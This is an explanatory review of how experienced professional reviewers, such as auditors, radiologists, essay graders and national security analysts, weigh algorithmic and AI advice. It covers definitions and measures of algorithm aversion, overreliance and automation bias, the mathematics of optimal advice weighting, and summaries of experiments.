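# Overreliance and algorithm aversion among experienced professional reviewers

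## How reliance on a machine's advice is defined and measured

Auditors, radiologists, pathologists, judges, caseworkers, admissions officers and graders judge cases or check other people's work, and many of them now see a machine's output on a case before they decide it. The output may be a risk score, a numerical estimate, a flag on a suspicious patch of a scan or a recommendation. *Algorithmic advice* means any of these outputs, whether it comes from a simple statistical model or an AI system. The *reviewer* is the professional who receives the advice and makes the final decision.

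A reviewer who receives a machine's advice can err in two opposite ways, by rejecting advice that is right or by following advice that is wrong. Institutions that leave a human in charge usually hope that an experienced person will catch the machine's mistakes, and the central question in this field is whether experience gives that protection. The question is hard to answer, partly because researchers have measured different things under similar names.

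An admissions officer at a business school might read an application and predict that the applicant will finish at the 60th percentile of the class. If a model built from past students' records then predicts the 80th, she might go back through the file and enter 65. (The task comes from the forecasting experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which popularized that phrase, but the three numbers do not.) We can't tell from these numbers whether she made a mistake, because that depends on where the applicant eventually finishes. We also can't tell whether she discounted the prediction because it came from a model, since we would need to know what she would have done if a colleague had suggested 80.

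### Comparing sources and comparing with the truth

*Algorithm aversion* means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving it more weight for the same reason. The cleanest test for either is a *label experiment*, in which everyone sees the same advice and only its stated origin differs. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the figure of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and let them guess again. Some read that the figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, others that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only averaged the estimates. People moved 45% of the way toward the figure under the algorithm label and 30% under the human one, which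 shows algorithm appreciation among lay people on a guessing task.

Dietvorst and colleagues originally used "algorithm aversion" more broadly, to mean people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In most of their experiments the human forecaster was the participant, and Logg and colleagues object that such a choice cannot isolate a distaste for machines. People routinely overrate their own judgment relative to anyone else's, so someone who prefers her own forecast to a model's may distrust the model or may just overrate her own forecast. This ambiguity is worst for experienced reviewers, who have more reason than most to trust themselves.

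*Overreliance* means following wrong advice when one's own judgment was, or would have been, right. It does not involve comparing sources. *Underreliance* means rejecting right advice and keeping one's own wrong judgment, and *appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To apply any of these terms, a researcher needs *ground truth*, an independently established right answer to score the decision against.

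One reviewer can therefore show both aversion and overreliance. Suppose that when the officer is right and a machine gives her a wrong answer, she switches to the machine's answer 4 times in 10, but she would switch 6 times in 10 if the same wrong answer came from a colleague. She is averse to algorithms because she follows the machine less often than she would a colleague, and she overrelies on them because she still accepts some of the machine's wrong answers. Researchers running a label experiment would report the aversion, while researchers scoring her decisions would report the overreliance. The two findings are compatible because they address different questions.

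*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, and it causes some overreliance. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish two errors that commonly follow from it. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong output, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of a harmless spot because the software marked it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumor that the software left unmarked. Either the bias or an error can occur without the other. A reviewer who has stopped checking makes no such errors while the machine is right, and a reviewer who checks every case carefully can still reason her way from a correct answer to a wrong one. A researcher therefore cannot tell from an error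 rate alone whether a reviewer has automation bias.

A more specific measure is the *negative consultation*, a case in which a reviewer drops a correct first judgment after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measures automation bias by the frequency of such cases, which it puts at about 7% among 28 pathology experts. The advantage of this measure is that the reviewer's correct answer is recorded before the machine's output appears. It cannot be used when reviewers see the case and the output together, because they record no first judgment. Researchers then have to compare a group working with the machine against a group working without it. The measure can also overstate the machine's influence when days or weeks separate the two judgments, because some reviewers would change a right answer to a wrong one even without the advice.

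### The weight of advice

For numerical estimates researchers have a finer instrument, which they took over from older work on how people use one another's advice. In the *judge-advisor design* a person (the "judge", in a courtroom or not) makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then makes a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

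$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

A weight of 0 means the reviewer didn't move toward the advice, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted it fully. The admissions officer moved from 60 to 65 when the advice was 80, so her weight is 5/20, or 0.25.

People in these experiments mostly move less than halfway toward the advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a game-show study, cites a typical weight of 0.2 to 0.3 from an early review and an average of 0.39 from a newer meta-analysis. Professionals receiving a machine's advice may move further in some settings. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system's help.

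The same average weight can result from very different individual responses to advice. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, report from earlier experiments that people chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of cases, took the plain average in about a fifth, and used some other weighting in the rest. An average weight of 0.4 can come from ten people who each moved 40% of the way, or from six who ignored the advice and four who adopted it fully. If the advice was badly wrong, the first group makes ten moderate errors and the second makes four serious ones.

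The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so every case of perfect agreement drops out of the data. Near-agreement can produce extreme weights. For example, a reviewer who starts at 79, sees 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 3. Researchers usually trim such values, resetting everything above 1 to 1 and everything below 0 to 0. Values outside this range seem to be rare (perhaps under 5% of cases, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high*), but trimming the negative ones loses information. A reviewer who moves away from the advice has reacted to it, possibly out of distrust, but after trimming she gets the same weight as one who never reacted. Trimming can also pull the average toward the middle of the scale, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

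One variant of the measure stays between 0 and 1 without trimming. It divides the size of the reviewer's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance between her final estimate and the advice. However, it doesn't show whether she moved toward the advice or away from it. If an officer's first estimate is 60 and the model advises 80, moving up to 65 gives 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25, and moving down to 50 gives 10/(10 + 30), which is also 0.25.

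Even a perfectly behaved weight would measure only how far someone moved. Whether she *should* have moved that far is a separate calculation.

### How far a reviewer should move

Suppose a reviewer's own estimates scatter around the truth with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the machine's with variance $\sigma_m^2$. Suppose also that neither leans systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. If she gives the advice a weight of $w$, her final estimate is $(1-w)$ times her own plus $w$ times the machine's, and its error variance is

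$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\sigma_r^2 + w^2\sigma_m^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-w)\sigma_r^2 = w\,\sigma_m^2$, and hence the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

The advice should get a weight equal to the variance of the reviewer's own estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the advice. Bednarik and Schultze reach the same result by finding the true value that would make the two estimates most likely.

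If the reviewer and the machine each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best weight on the machine's advice is 100/200, or 0.5, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The common rule that people should split the difference is based on this case. If the reviewer becomes more skilled and her standard deviation falls to 5 while the machine's stays at 10, the best weight drops to 25/125, or 0.2. She should move less toward the machine's estimate because her own is now more accurate. Researchers who held everyone to the standard of 0.5 would mistake her correct weight of 0.2 for stubbornness.

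The skilled reviewer can also move too far toward the machine's advice. At a weight of 0.5, her standard deviation is about 5.6, which is worse than the 5 she had before she saw any advice. She breaks even at a weight of 0.4. At 0.39, the average weight in the advice experiments, she would gain almost nothing from advice that could have made her more accurate.

Reviewers who move little toward the advice may be wrong to do so, because they may have misjudged their own ability. Suppose a reviewer and a machine both make errors with a standard deviation of 10, but the reviewer believes that her error variance is only a third of the machine's. She therefore gives the advice a weight of 0.25, which reduces her error variance from 100 to 62.5, whereas equal weighting would reduce it to 50. She is underusing good advice because she overrates herself, and she might treat a colleague's estimate the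 same way. A low weight alone could therefore reflect superior skill, overconfidence or algorithm aversion. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs to know how accurate the reviewer and the machine each are, and to compare her response with her response to the same advice labeled as coming from a human.

The assumption of independent errors deserves some suspicion too. Reviewer and machine often work from the same file, and a model trained on past reviewers' decisions may well repeat their mistakes. Yaniv (2006), in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, notes that the gains from combining opinions shrink as the opinions become more correlated or more biased. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, the best weight becomes

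$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_r^2 - \rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_m}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_m^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_m}$$

When the reviewer and the machine are equally accurate, correlation between their errors leaves the weight on the machine's advice at 0.5 but reduces the benefit of combining their estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is about 8.7, compared with 7.1 when their errors are uncorrelated. For the skilled reviewer, whose standard deviation is 5 against the machine's 10, the weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 at a correlation of 0.3 and to zero at 0.5, where she can do no better than ignore the machine. Hardly anyone knows $\rho$ for their own caseload, so this is more a warning to people who interpret studies than a rule that a working reviewer could apply.

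### One hundred yes-or-no files

Many reviewers choose between only two answers. A loan officer grants or refuses a loan, and a pathologist calls tissue malignant or benign. A reviewer who disagrees with the machine cannot compromise, so she must either keep her answer or switch.

In a hypothetical set of 100 such files with known right answers, the reviewer decides each one, sees the machine's answer, and decides again. Her first answer and the machine's are both right in 65 files, only the machine's is right in 20, only hers is right in 10, and neither is right in 5. She keeps her answer whenever the machine agrees with it. When they disagree, she switches to the machine's answer in 10 of the 20 files where it is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong.

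| First answer | Machine | Final answer | Files | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 65 | Agreement on the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | Appropriate reliance: she took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance: she rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance (a negative consultation) |
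| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Shared error |

She finishes with 81 right. The advice helped her, since she would have got 75 right alone, but she would have got 85 by copying the machine every time and 95 by always knowing which of the two to believe. Underreliance caused 10 of her errors and overreliance caused 4. Copying the machine every time would have produced all 10 possible cases of overreliance and still beaten her score, so a low overreliance count does not by itself indicate good performance.

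The figure of 95 may be unfair to her. It assumes that a perfect reader could tell from the 30 disputed files who was right. If the files don't reveal this, the sensible policy is to follow the machine in all 30, since it is right in 20 of them, and she could not be blamed for the 10 resulting errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the case-by-case definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, and add that the definition produces odd diagnoses. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone appears to rely on the AI too little, yet researchers who score such teams case by case often attribute most of the loss to accepting bad advice, which the definition counts as overreliance.

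To fix this, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker goes with the machine, and compare it with the share that a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose. The reviewer above accepts the machine's advice in 14 of 30 disagreements, or 47%. If the files contain enough information to sort them perfectly, the right share is 20 of 30, or 67%, so overall she relies on the machine too little. Guo and colleagues then separate the loss from accepting too often or too seldom from the loss from accepting in the wrong cases. If all 14 of her acceptances had been on files where the machine was right, she would have got 89 files right. She got 81, and the best possible result was 95, so she lost 6 files by accepting too seldom and 8 by accepting in the wrong cases. Her choices were little better than chance, since accepting the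 machine's advice in 14 disagreements picked at random would have given her just under 80 right on average.

The second loss is more relevant to whether experience protects reviewers, because expertise is supposed to help them tell good advice from bad in each file. Reviewers can be taught fairly easily to accept advice more or less often overall.

### What to count, and out of how many

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose two ratios to separate the two errors. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of files on which the reviewer switched to the machine's answer, out of those where she was at first wrong and the machine was right, here 10 of 20, or 50%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share on which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was at first right and the machine was wrong, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Both ratios leave out files where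 the two agreed from the start, because those files don't show whether she was relying on the machine or on herself.

The ratios can change independently. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 online participants classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. Participants given only the advice switched to it in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where it would have misled them. When the system also highlighted the words behind its classification, the first figure rose to 39% and the second hardly changed, at 69%, a difference that a single score would have obscured. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice from AI systems that combine several types of data, also shows why the two should be scored separately. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance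 by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance only by whether the final decision matched right or wrong advice, while ten also took the person's first answer into account, as Schemmer and colleagues do. The choice greatly affects the reported rates. In the 100 files, the machine is wrong on 15 and the reviewer ends up wrong on 9 of those, so her overreliance rate by final decisions alone is 60%. If only the 10 of those files where she started out right are counted, she ends up wrong on 4, a rate of 40%. The rates differ because of the 5 shared errors, which she would have made without the machine. For underreliance, the difference is larger and in the other direction. She ends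 up wrong on 10 of the 85 files where the machine is right, a rate of 12%, but the rate is 50% if only the 20 of those files where her first answer was wrong are counted.

Some researchers instead report how often people's final decisions agree with the machine, or how often they switch. Her agreement rate is 84% and her switching rate is 14%, but neither measures whether she was right.

Comparisons between experts and novices are especially sensitive to these choices, because a reviewer can abandon a right answer only if she had one. If a novice reviews the same 15 files on which the machine is wrong, he might get 5 right at first and then abandon 3 of those answers, where the experienced reviewer got 10 right and abandoned 4. The expert has more negative consultations, 4 to 3, but she gave up a smaller share of her right answers, 40% compared with 60%. She also ends up wrong on fewer files,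 9 compared with 13. A finding that experienced people "show more automation bias" could therefore reflect any of these measures, and another measure might reverse it, so readers need to know what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

Having reviewers answer before they see the machine's advice makes these finer measures possible, but it may also change the behavior under study, because reviewers may defend an answer they have already given. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this design, and 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, who seldom had much expertise that wrong advice could override.

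## Algorithm aversion: when experts discount good advice

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting human behavior. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgment, while in statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines a few recorded facts. Meehl concluded that the formulas were more accurate. Logg and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's account that clinical psychologists reacted with "hostility and disbelief". They add that for decades the evidence of such resistance consisted of anecdotes that researchers repeated without testing.

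The anecdotes don't show why the clinicians objected. A clinician might have disliked using a formula to judge her patients, which would be algorithm aversion. She might have trusted her own skill, which would be justified if she predicted better than the formula. Or she might have been willing to use the formula but combined it badly with what she had learned in the consulting room. These cases would look much the same to an observer, who would see a clinician read the formula's answer and barely change her own. Experiments published since 2019 help to separate these explanations, although most of them used machines that are now old.

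### Auditors and evidence from an AI system

A bank's managers have a reason to prefer a low estimate of its losses on bad loans, because it makes profits look higher. Auditors check these estimates with help from their firm's valuation specialists, and the large audit firms have been building AI systems to do some of the specialists' work. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors treat the same evidence differently when it comes from such a system.

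*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the paper, describes an experiment with 170 senior associates from the four largest accounting firms, who averaged about four years of experience. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. They all read that, by their firm's own calculations, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some read that the figures behind this came from in-house specialists, and others read that they came from a proprietary AI system called Amadeus. Both groups read identical descriptions of accuracy and reliability. Each auditor then proposed a correction to the bank's estimate.

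The researchers also varied how management had valued the property that secured the loans. In one version management applied market data to every property in a uniform way, though it had picked only the two most favorable of the three price indices that the audit firm consulted. In the other version loan officers and credit analysts updated the values by their own judgment, using a variety of methods. The published paper describes this as a contrast between relatively objective and subjective inputs. On average the auditors proposed these corrections:

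| How management valued the property | Contrary evidence from specialists | Contrary evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgment of loan officers and analysts | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When management had based its estimate on market data, the auditors proposed a correction 43% smaller if the contrary evidence came from the AI system. The source of the evidence made no significant difference when management had relied on judgment. The auditors therefore deferred most to management when evidence from the AI system contradicted an estimate that looked rigorous. That estimate was less rigorous than it looked, because management had chosen which indices to use.

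The auditors' stated opinions showed little sign of this. They agreed about equally that their firm considered the source credible, whether it was the specialists (5.9 out of 7) or the AI system (5.6). They also thought better of management's evidence when it rested on market data, whichever source contradicted it. But a good opinion of management's evidence led to a clearly smaller correction only when the opposing evidence came from the AI system. This kind of aversion could stay hidden until a reviewer has a respectable reason to reject the AI system's evidence.

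Only the label on the evidence changed, so this is fairly direct, though not very strong, evidence that some professionals discount a machine because it is a machine. The researchers excluded 29 of 199 respondents who misremembered either the source or management's method. With all 199 included, the effect's dependence on management's method is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16, one-tailed). Because these exclusions came after random assignment, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The case also has no known correct answer, and a smaller correction is worse only if the firm's evidence was sound. Only 4% of the auditors had ever worked with AI on an audit, so most were reacting to something unfamiliar.

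Later work suggests the effect is easy to change. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a follow-up by two of the same researchers, in which reliance depended on how the firm described its AI's adaptability. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) reports experiments in which auditors discounted AI-based advice after thinking about their weakest skills, but not after thinking about their strongest.

### National security professionals who discounted everyone

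In Logg and colleagues' guessing experiment, lay people relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. In a later experiment, the researchers compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed a person's weight and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, then answered again.

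The lay people again moved further toward the algorithm's advice than toward human advice. The professionals moved little toward either, less than the roughly 30% common in such experiments. This isn't algorithm aversion by the strict definition, because they gave human advice no more weight. Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding that experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating a verdict.

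To measure how much this reduced the professionals' accuracy, the researchers used the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no event, it adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to "yes" and "no", so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. The professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human. When it was labeled as an algorithm's, the lay people were more accurate, apparently because they used the advice.

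That comparison rests on only three events, and the quality of the advice varied. It was excellent on Tesla, giving a 20% chance of reaching a target that the company narrowly missed. It was middling on Brexit, giving a 54% chance to something that did happen (a score of 0.42). It was bad on sanctions, giving a 12% chance of sanctions that came on December 29 (a score of 1.55). A professional who had started with a higher figure on that question was right to ignore the advice, and three other events might have ranked the groups differently. The two groups also differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, they were older on average, and they rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.7 on a seven-point scale. The experiment therefore shows that these professionals gave the advice little weight, but it is weaker evidence that this made them less accurate.

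Another of Logg and colleagues' experiments suggests one reason people resist algorithms' advice. They asked 403 lay people to stake a bonus on either an algorithm's estimate or a human's. Some chose between the algorithm and another participant, and others between the algorithm and themselves. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of the first group and 66% of the second. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, so the drop seems to reflect trust in themselves rather than distrust of algorithms.

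A newer experiment also found little sign that the source of advice matters. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 US Army cadets at West Point classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features. They then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that chance could easily explain. They switched more often when they read that the advisor had gone through extensive testing (8.5%) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%).

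Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44% of the cadets' trials, meaning that the cadets did not follow correct AI advice. But the 44% seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, since its base of 516 trials is close to the number of all the easier trials in which cadets received AI advice. The researchers note that staying with a first answer can reflect confidence in it as well as distrust of the system.

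### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

The experiments above can show whether people adjust their judgments less when advice comes from a machine, but not how professionals combine the machine's output with their own reading of a case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for the problem in that combination. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from the records of 324 past patients. Depending on the condition, a radiologist saw the image alone or with an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The system was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. Such a panel can be wrong, but the main results held when the researchers set the standard in several other ways.

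The AI agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, but seeing its predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18% when the predictions were visible. They were also able to use extra information, since the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

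To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It works in odds. Suppose a radiologist, working alone, gives a condition a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the AI's output is one that turns up six times as often in patients who have the condition as in patients who don't. If that output is independent of what she has seen, Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%. The model allows her to weigh each part wrongly:

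$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor of six in this example. A rational radiologist who measured this strength correctly would have $b = d = 1$. In the model that fitted the data best, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at about 32% instead of 60%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

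Underweighting can't fully explain the results. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but too little, still benefits from the AI. Yet these radiologists did worse with the AI when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range, or when they would have been confident on their own that a condition was absent. The best-fitting model explains this by assuming that radiologists also treat the AI's output as separate evidence, even though it partly repeats what they already know because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image.

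This error can send her in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and that the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, the figure is a warning. But the radiologist has noticed a distinct shadow on the film and puts the chance at 70%. If the AI usually gives about 60% for films with a shadow like that, then 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her estimate. If she treats the 30% as fresh evidence of disease, she raises it, and with the weights above she would go from 70% to about 75%. (The numbers in both examples are invented, apart from the two weights.)

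In 22.5% of readings, as in this case, the AI's output pointed one way on its own and the other way once the radiologist's own reading was taken into account. Access to the AI increased the average error on those readings by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22. In about 25% of readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would still move in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, she would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how often they occurred, these gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average showed no benefit.

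Telling radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore backfire, because they would give more weight to evidence they already count twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

At least on average, justified confidence doesn't explain why the radiologists gave the AI little weight, because the benchmark accounts for each radiologist's own accuracy. Dislike is harder to rule out. Only 16% of participants considered the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice, but the auditors also rated their sources favorably. No radiologist received a colleague's opinion in place of the AI's, so radiologists might make the same errors with human advice. The researchers also leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how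 the AI works. The averages also hide much variation, since 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI assistance.

### Graders who overrode GPT-4

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) measured the harm from discounting good advice in a real recruitment round. A nonprofit in Ghana hires recent graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays, and evaluators, either staff members or former fellows, grade each one from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Applicants need 18 points to be invited to a day of interviews and exercises. In 2023 the researchers randomly divided 697 applications into three groups. In one group a human evaluator's grades decided who was invited, and in another GPT-4's grades did. In the third, the assisted group, an evaluator entered a first grade, saw GPT-4's, and then entered the final grade, which counted. The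 interviewers didn't know which group an applicant was in.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human grades | Change with GPT-4's grades | Change with assisted grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the score for an invitation | 59.3% | +29.5 points | +6.0 points |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | +17.4 points | +4.9 points |
| Accepted the offer | 14.9% | +10.9 points | +1.9 points |

None of the changes in the assisted group was statistically significant. The 1.9-point estimate for hiring is imprecise, so a gain of several points is still possible, but assistance did significantly worse than full automation.

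Some of the gain from automation came from more lenient grading. GPT-4 gave a higher grade than the human evaluator on 56% of the essays and a lower one on only 8%, so more applicants got a chance at the interview. By the table's estimates, about 43% of those who passed on GPT-4's grades received an offer, compared with about 35% on human grades. Leniency alone should have lowered that share by letting weaker candidates through. GPT-4 also ranked applicants better. Among the 30 or so top-scoring applicants in each group, offers were 25 percentage points more common when GPT-4 had done the grading, although the samples are small.

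The evaluators in the assisted group made little use of GPT-4's grades. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed 81% of the time. They were especially unwilling to raise a grade, overriding GPT-4 in 87% of cases when its grade was higher than theirs and in 45% when it was lower. This may have been partly sensible, since GPT-4's grades were about 0.7 points higher than the evaluators' on average, and someone who notices such a gap has reason to subtract it before taking the advice. But an evaluator who just keeps her first grade also loses useful information about which essays GPT-4 rated highly compared with the others.

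The evaluators may also have believed they could see something that GPT-4 was missing. Detection software flagged about 45% of the essays as written by a language model, and the rubric contained no penalty for that. When GPT-4 disagreed with them, evaluators were about 7 percentage points more likely to override it on these essays than on others. The gap widened during the round, possibly because they kept seeing GPT-4 fail to mark such essays down, and people often stop relying on an algorithm after it makes what looks like an error. What the evaluators believed they knew about these applicants didn't lead to significantly better hires.

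Awuah and colleagues connect the overriding with algorithm aversion, but the experiment can't establish that, because no evaluator saw a colleague's grade. Two evaluators who independently graded the same essay gave the same grade only 44% of the time, so they might well have overridden one another too. The experiment also measured hiring but not how well the recruits taught. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are much stronger. More accurate advice deserves more weight, so evaluators who overrode a current model as often would probably lose more by doing so.

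### A design that could separate the explanations

To tell dislike of machines from confidence, researchers need a label experiment with ground truth in which each reviewer answers before she sees the advice. They would also have to state the same track record for the machine and the colleague, because a reviewer who changes her answer less after a machine's advice may believe the machine is less accurate rather than dislike it. That belief could be mistaken, and better information might change it. The cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that such information affects people.

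In this experiment, reviewers who dislike machines would revise their answers less when the advice is labeled as a machine's. Reviewers with justified confidence would respond equally to both labels, and the most accurate among them would revise least, by roughly the amount that the best-weight formula gives. Overconfident reviewers would also ignore the label, but the less accurate ones would hold on to their answers as firmly as the more accurate ones. To detect reviewers who combine evidence badly, the researchers would also have to vary the basis of the advice, drawing it sometimes from the file the reviewer has already read and sometimes from information she lacks. Reviewers who combine evidence well would revise more when the information is new to them, while those who overlook the overlap between the advice and what they have read would revise about as much in both cases.

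Kahn and colleagues come closest to this design. They recorded a first answer and varied the label, the description of testing and whether the advice was correct, but their participants were students doing a simple matching task. The auditors gave no estimate of their own before they saw the evidence, and the radiologists and graders never received advice from a person. So far, the evidence for dislike of the source is strongest among the auditors, but only when management's estimate rested on market data. The security professionals' indifference to the label seems better explained by confidence in themselves, justified or not, and the radiologists' errors by poorly combining the advice with their own judgment.

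Agarwal and colleagues cite two other results on radiologists that are relevant to the confidence explanation. In a 2024 reanalysis of the Agarwal team's data, Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from the AI. In a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

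## Automation bias: when experts accept wrong advice

The study of automation bias began with aircraft. When an autopilot flies the plane, the pilot has to notice its errors, and pilots sometimes miss them. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, recounts that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent and impaired their decisions. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have.

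Medical researchers later found similar errors among clinicians. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study, faulty alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

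These errors are harder to avoid in professional judgment than in flying. A pilot can often check an automated warning against a separate instrument, but a radiologist or an essay grader usually has to do the whole task herself to check the machine's answer. If she does that every time, the machine saves her no work.

### How reviewers come to accept a wrong answer

Some reviewers stop looking, which can lead to omission errors. A radiologist who expects software to mark the suspicious parts of a scan may study those parts and skim the rest, so she never forms her own view of the unmarked area. The evidence is mixed at best for making reviewers record their own answer first, which would fix the problem if lost attention were its only cause. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded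 heart sounds while an AI system became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not make them more accurate overall.

A reviewer may also look carefully, disagree with the machine and still give way, because she presumes that it is more competent than she is. This can be good reasoning. Suppose she answers yes-or-no cases correctly with probability $r$ and the machine does so with probability $m$, and suppose their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

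$$\frac{m(1-r)}{m(1-r) + r(1-m)}$$

If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and the machine 95%, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is 83%, so she should usually defer to it unless something in the file clearly shows that she is right. But a machine that is right in 95% of all cases may be right in only 60% of some unusual kind of case, and there the chance falls to 27%. A reviewer who doesn't know about this weakness will keep deferring because of the machine's overall record, and she will be wrong in nearly three out of four of those disagreements.

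*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen, even when they know the number is arbitrary. A teacher who sees an automated score of 5 before grading an essay may start from 5 and adjust too little, whether or not she trusts the system that produced it.

Reviewers can also influence the advice a conversational system gives them. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, who had 70 US physicians work through written cases either before or after an AI system gave its opinion. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the system's answer included all three diagnoses on the physician's list in 48% of cases when it had seen the list, but in only 3% when it answered first. Part of the agreement in the first group therefore reflects the physician's own opinion and is not independent confirmation.

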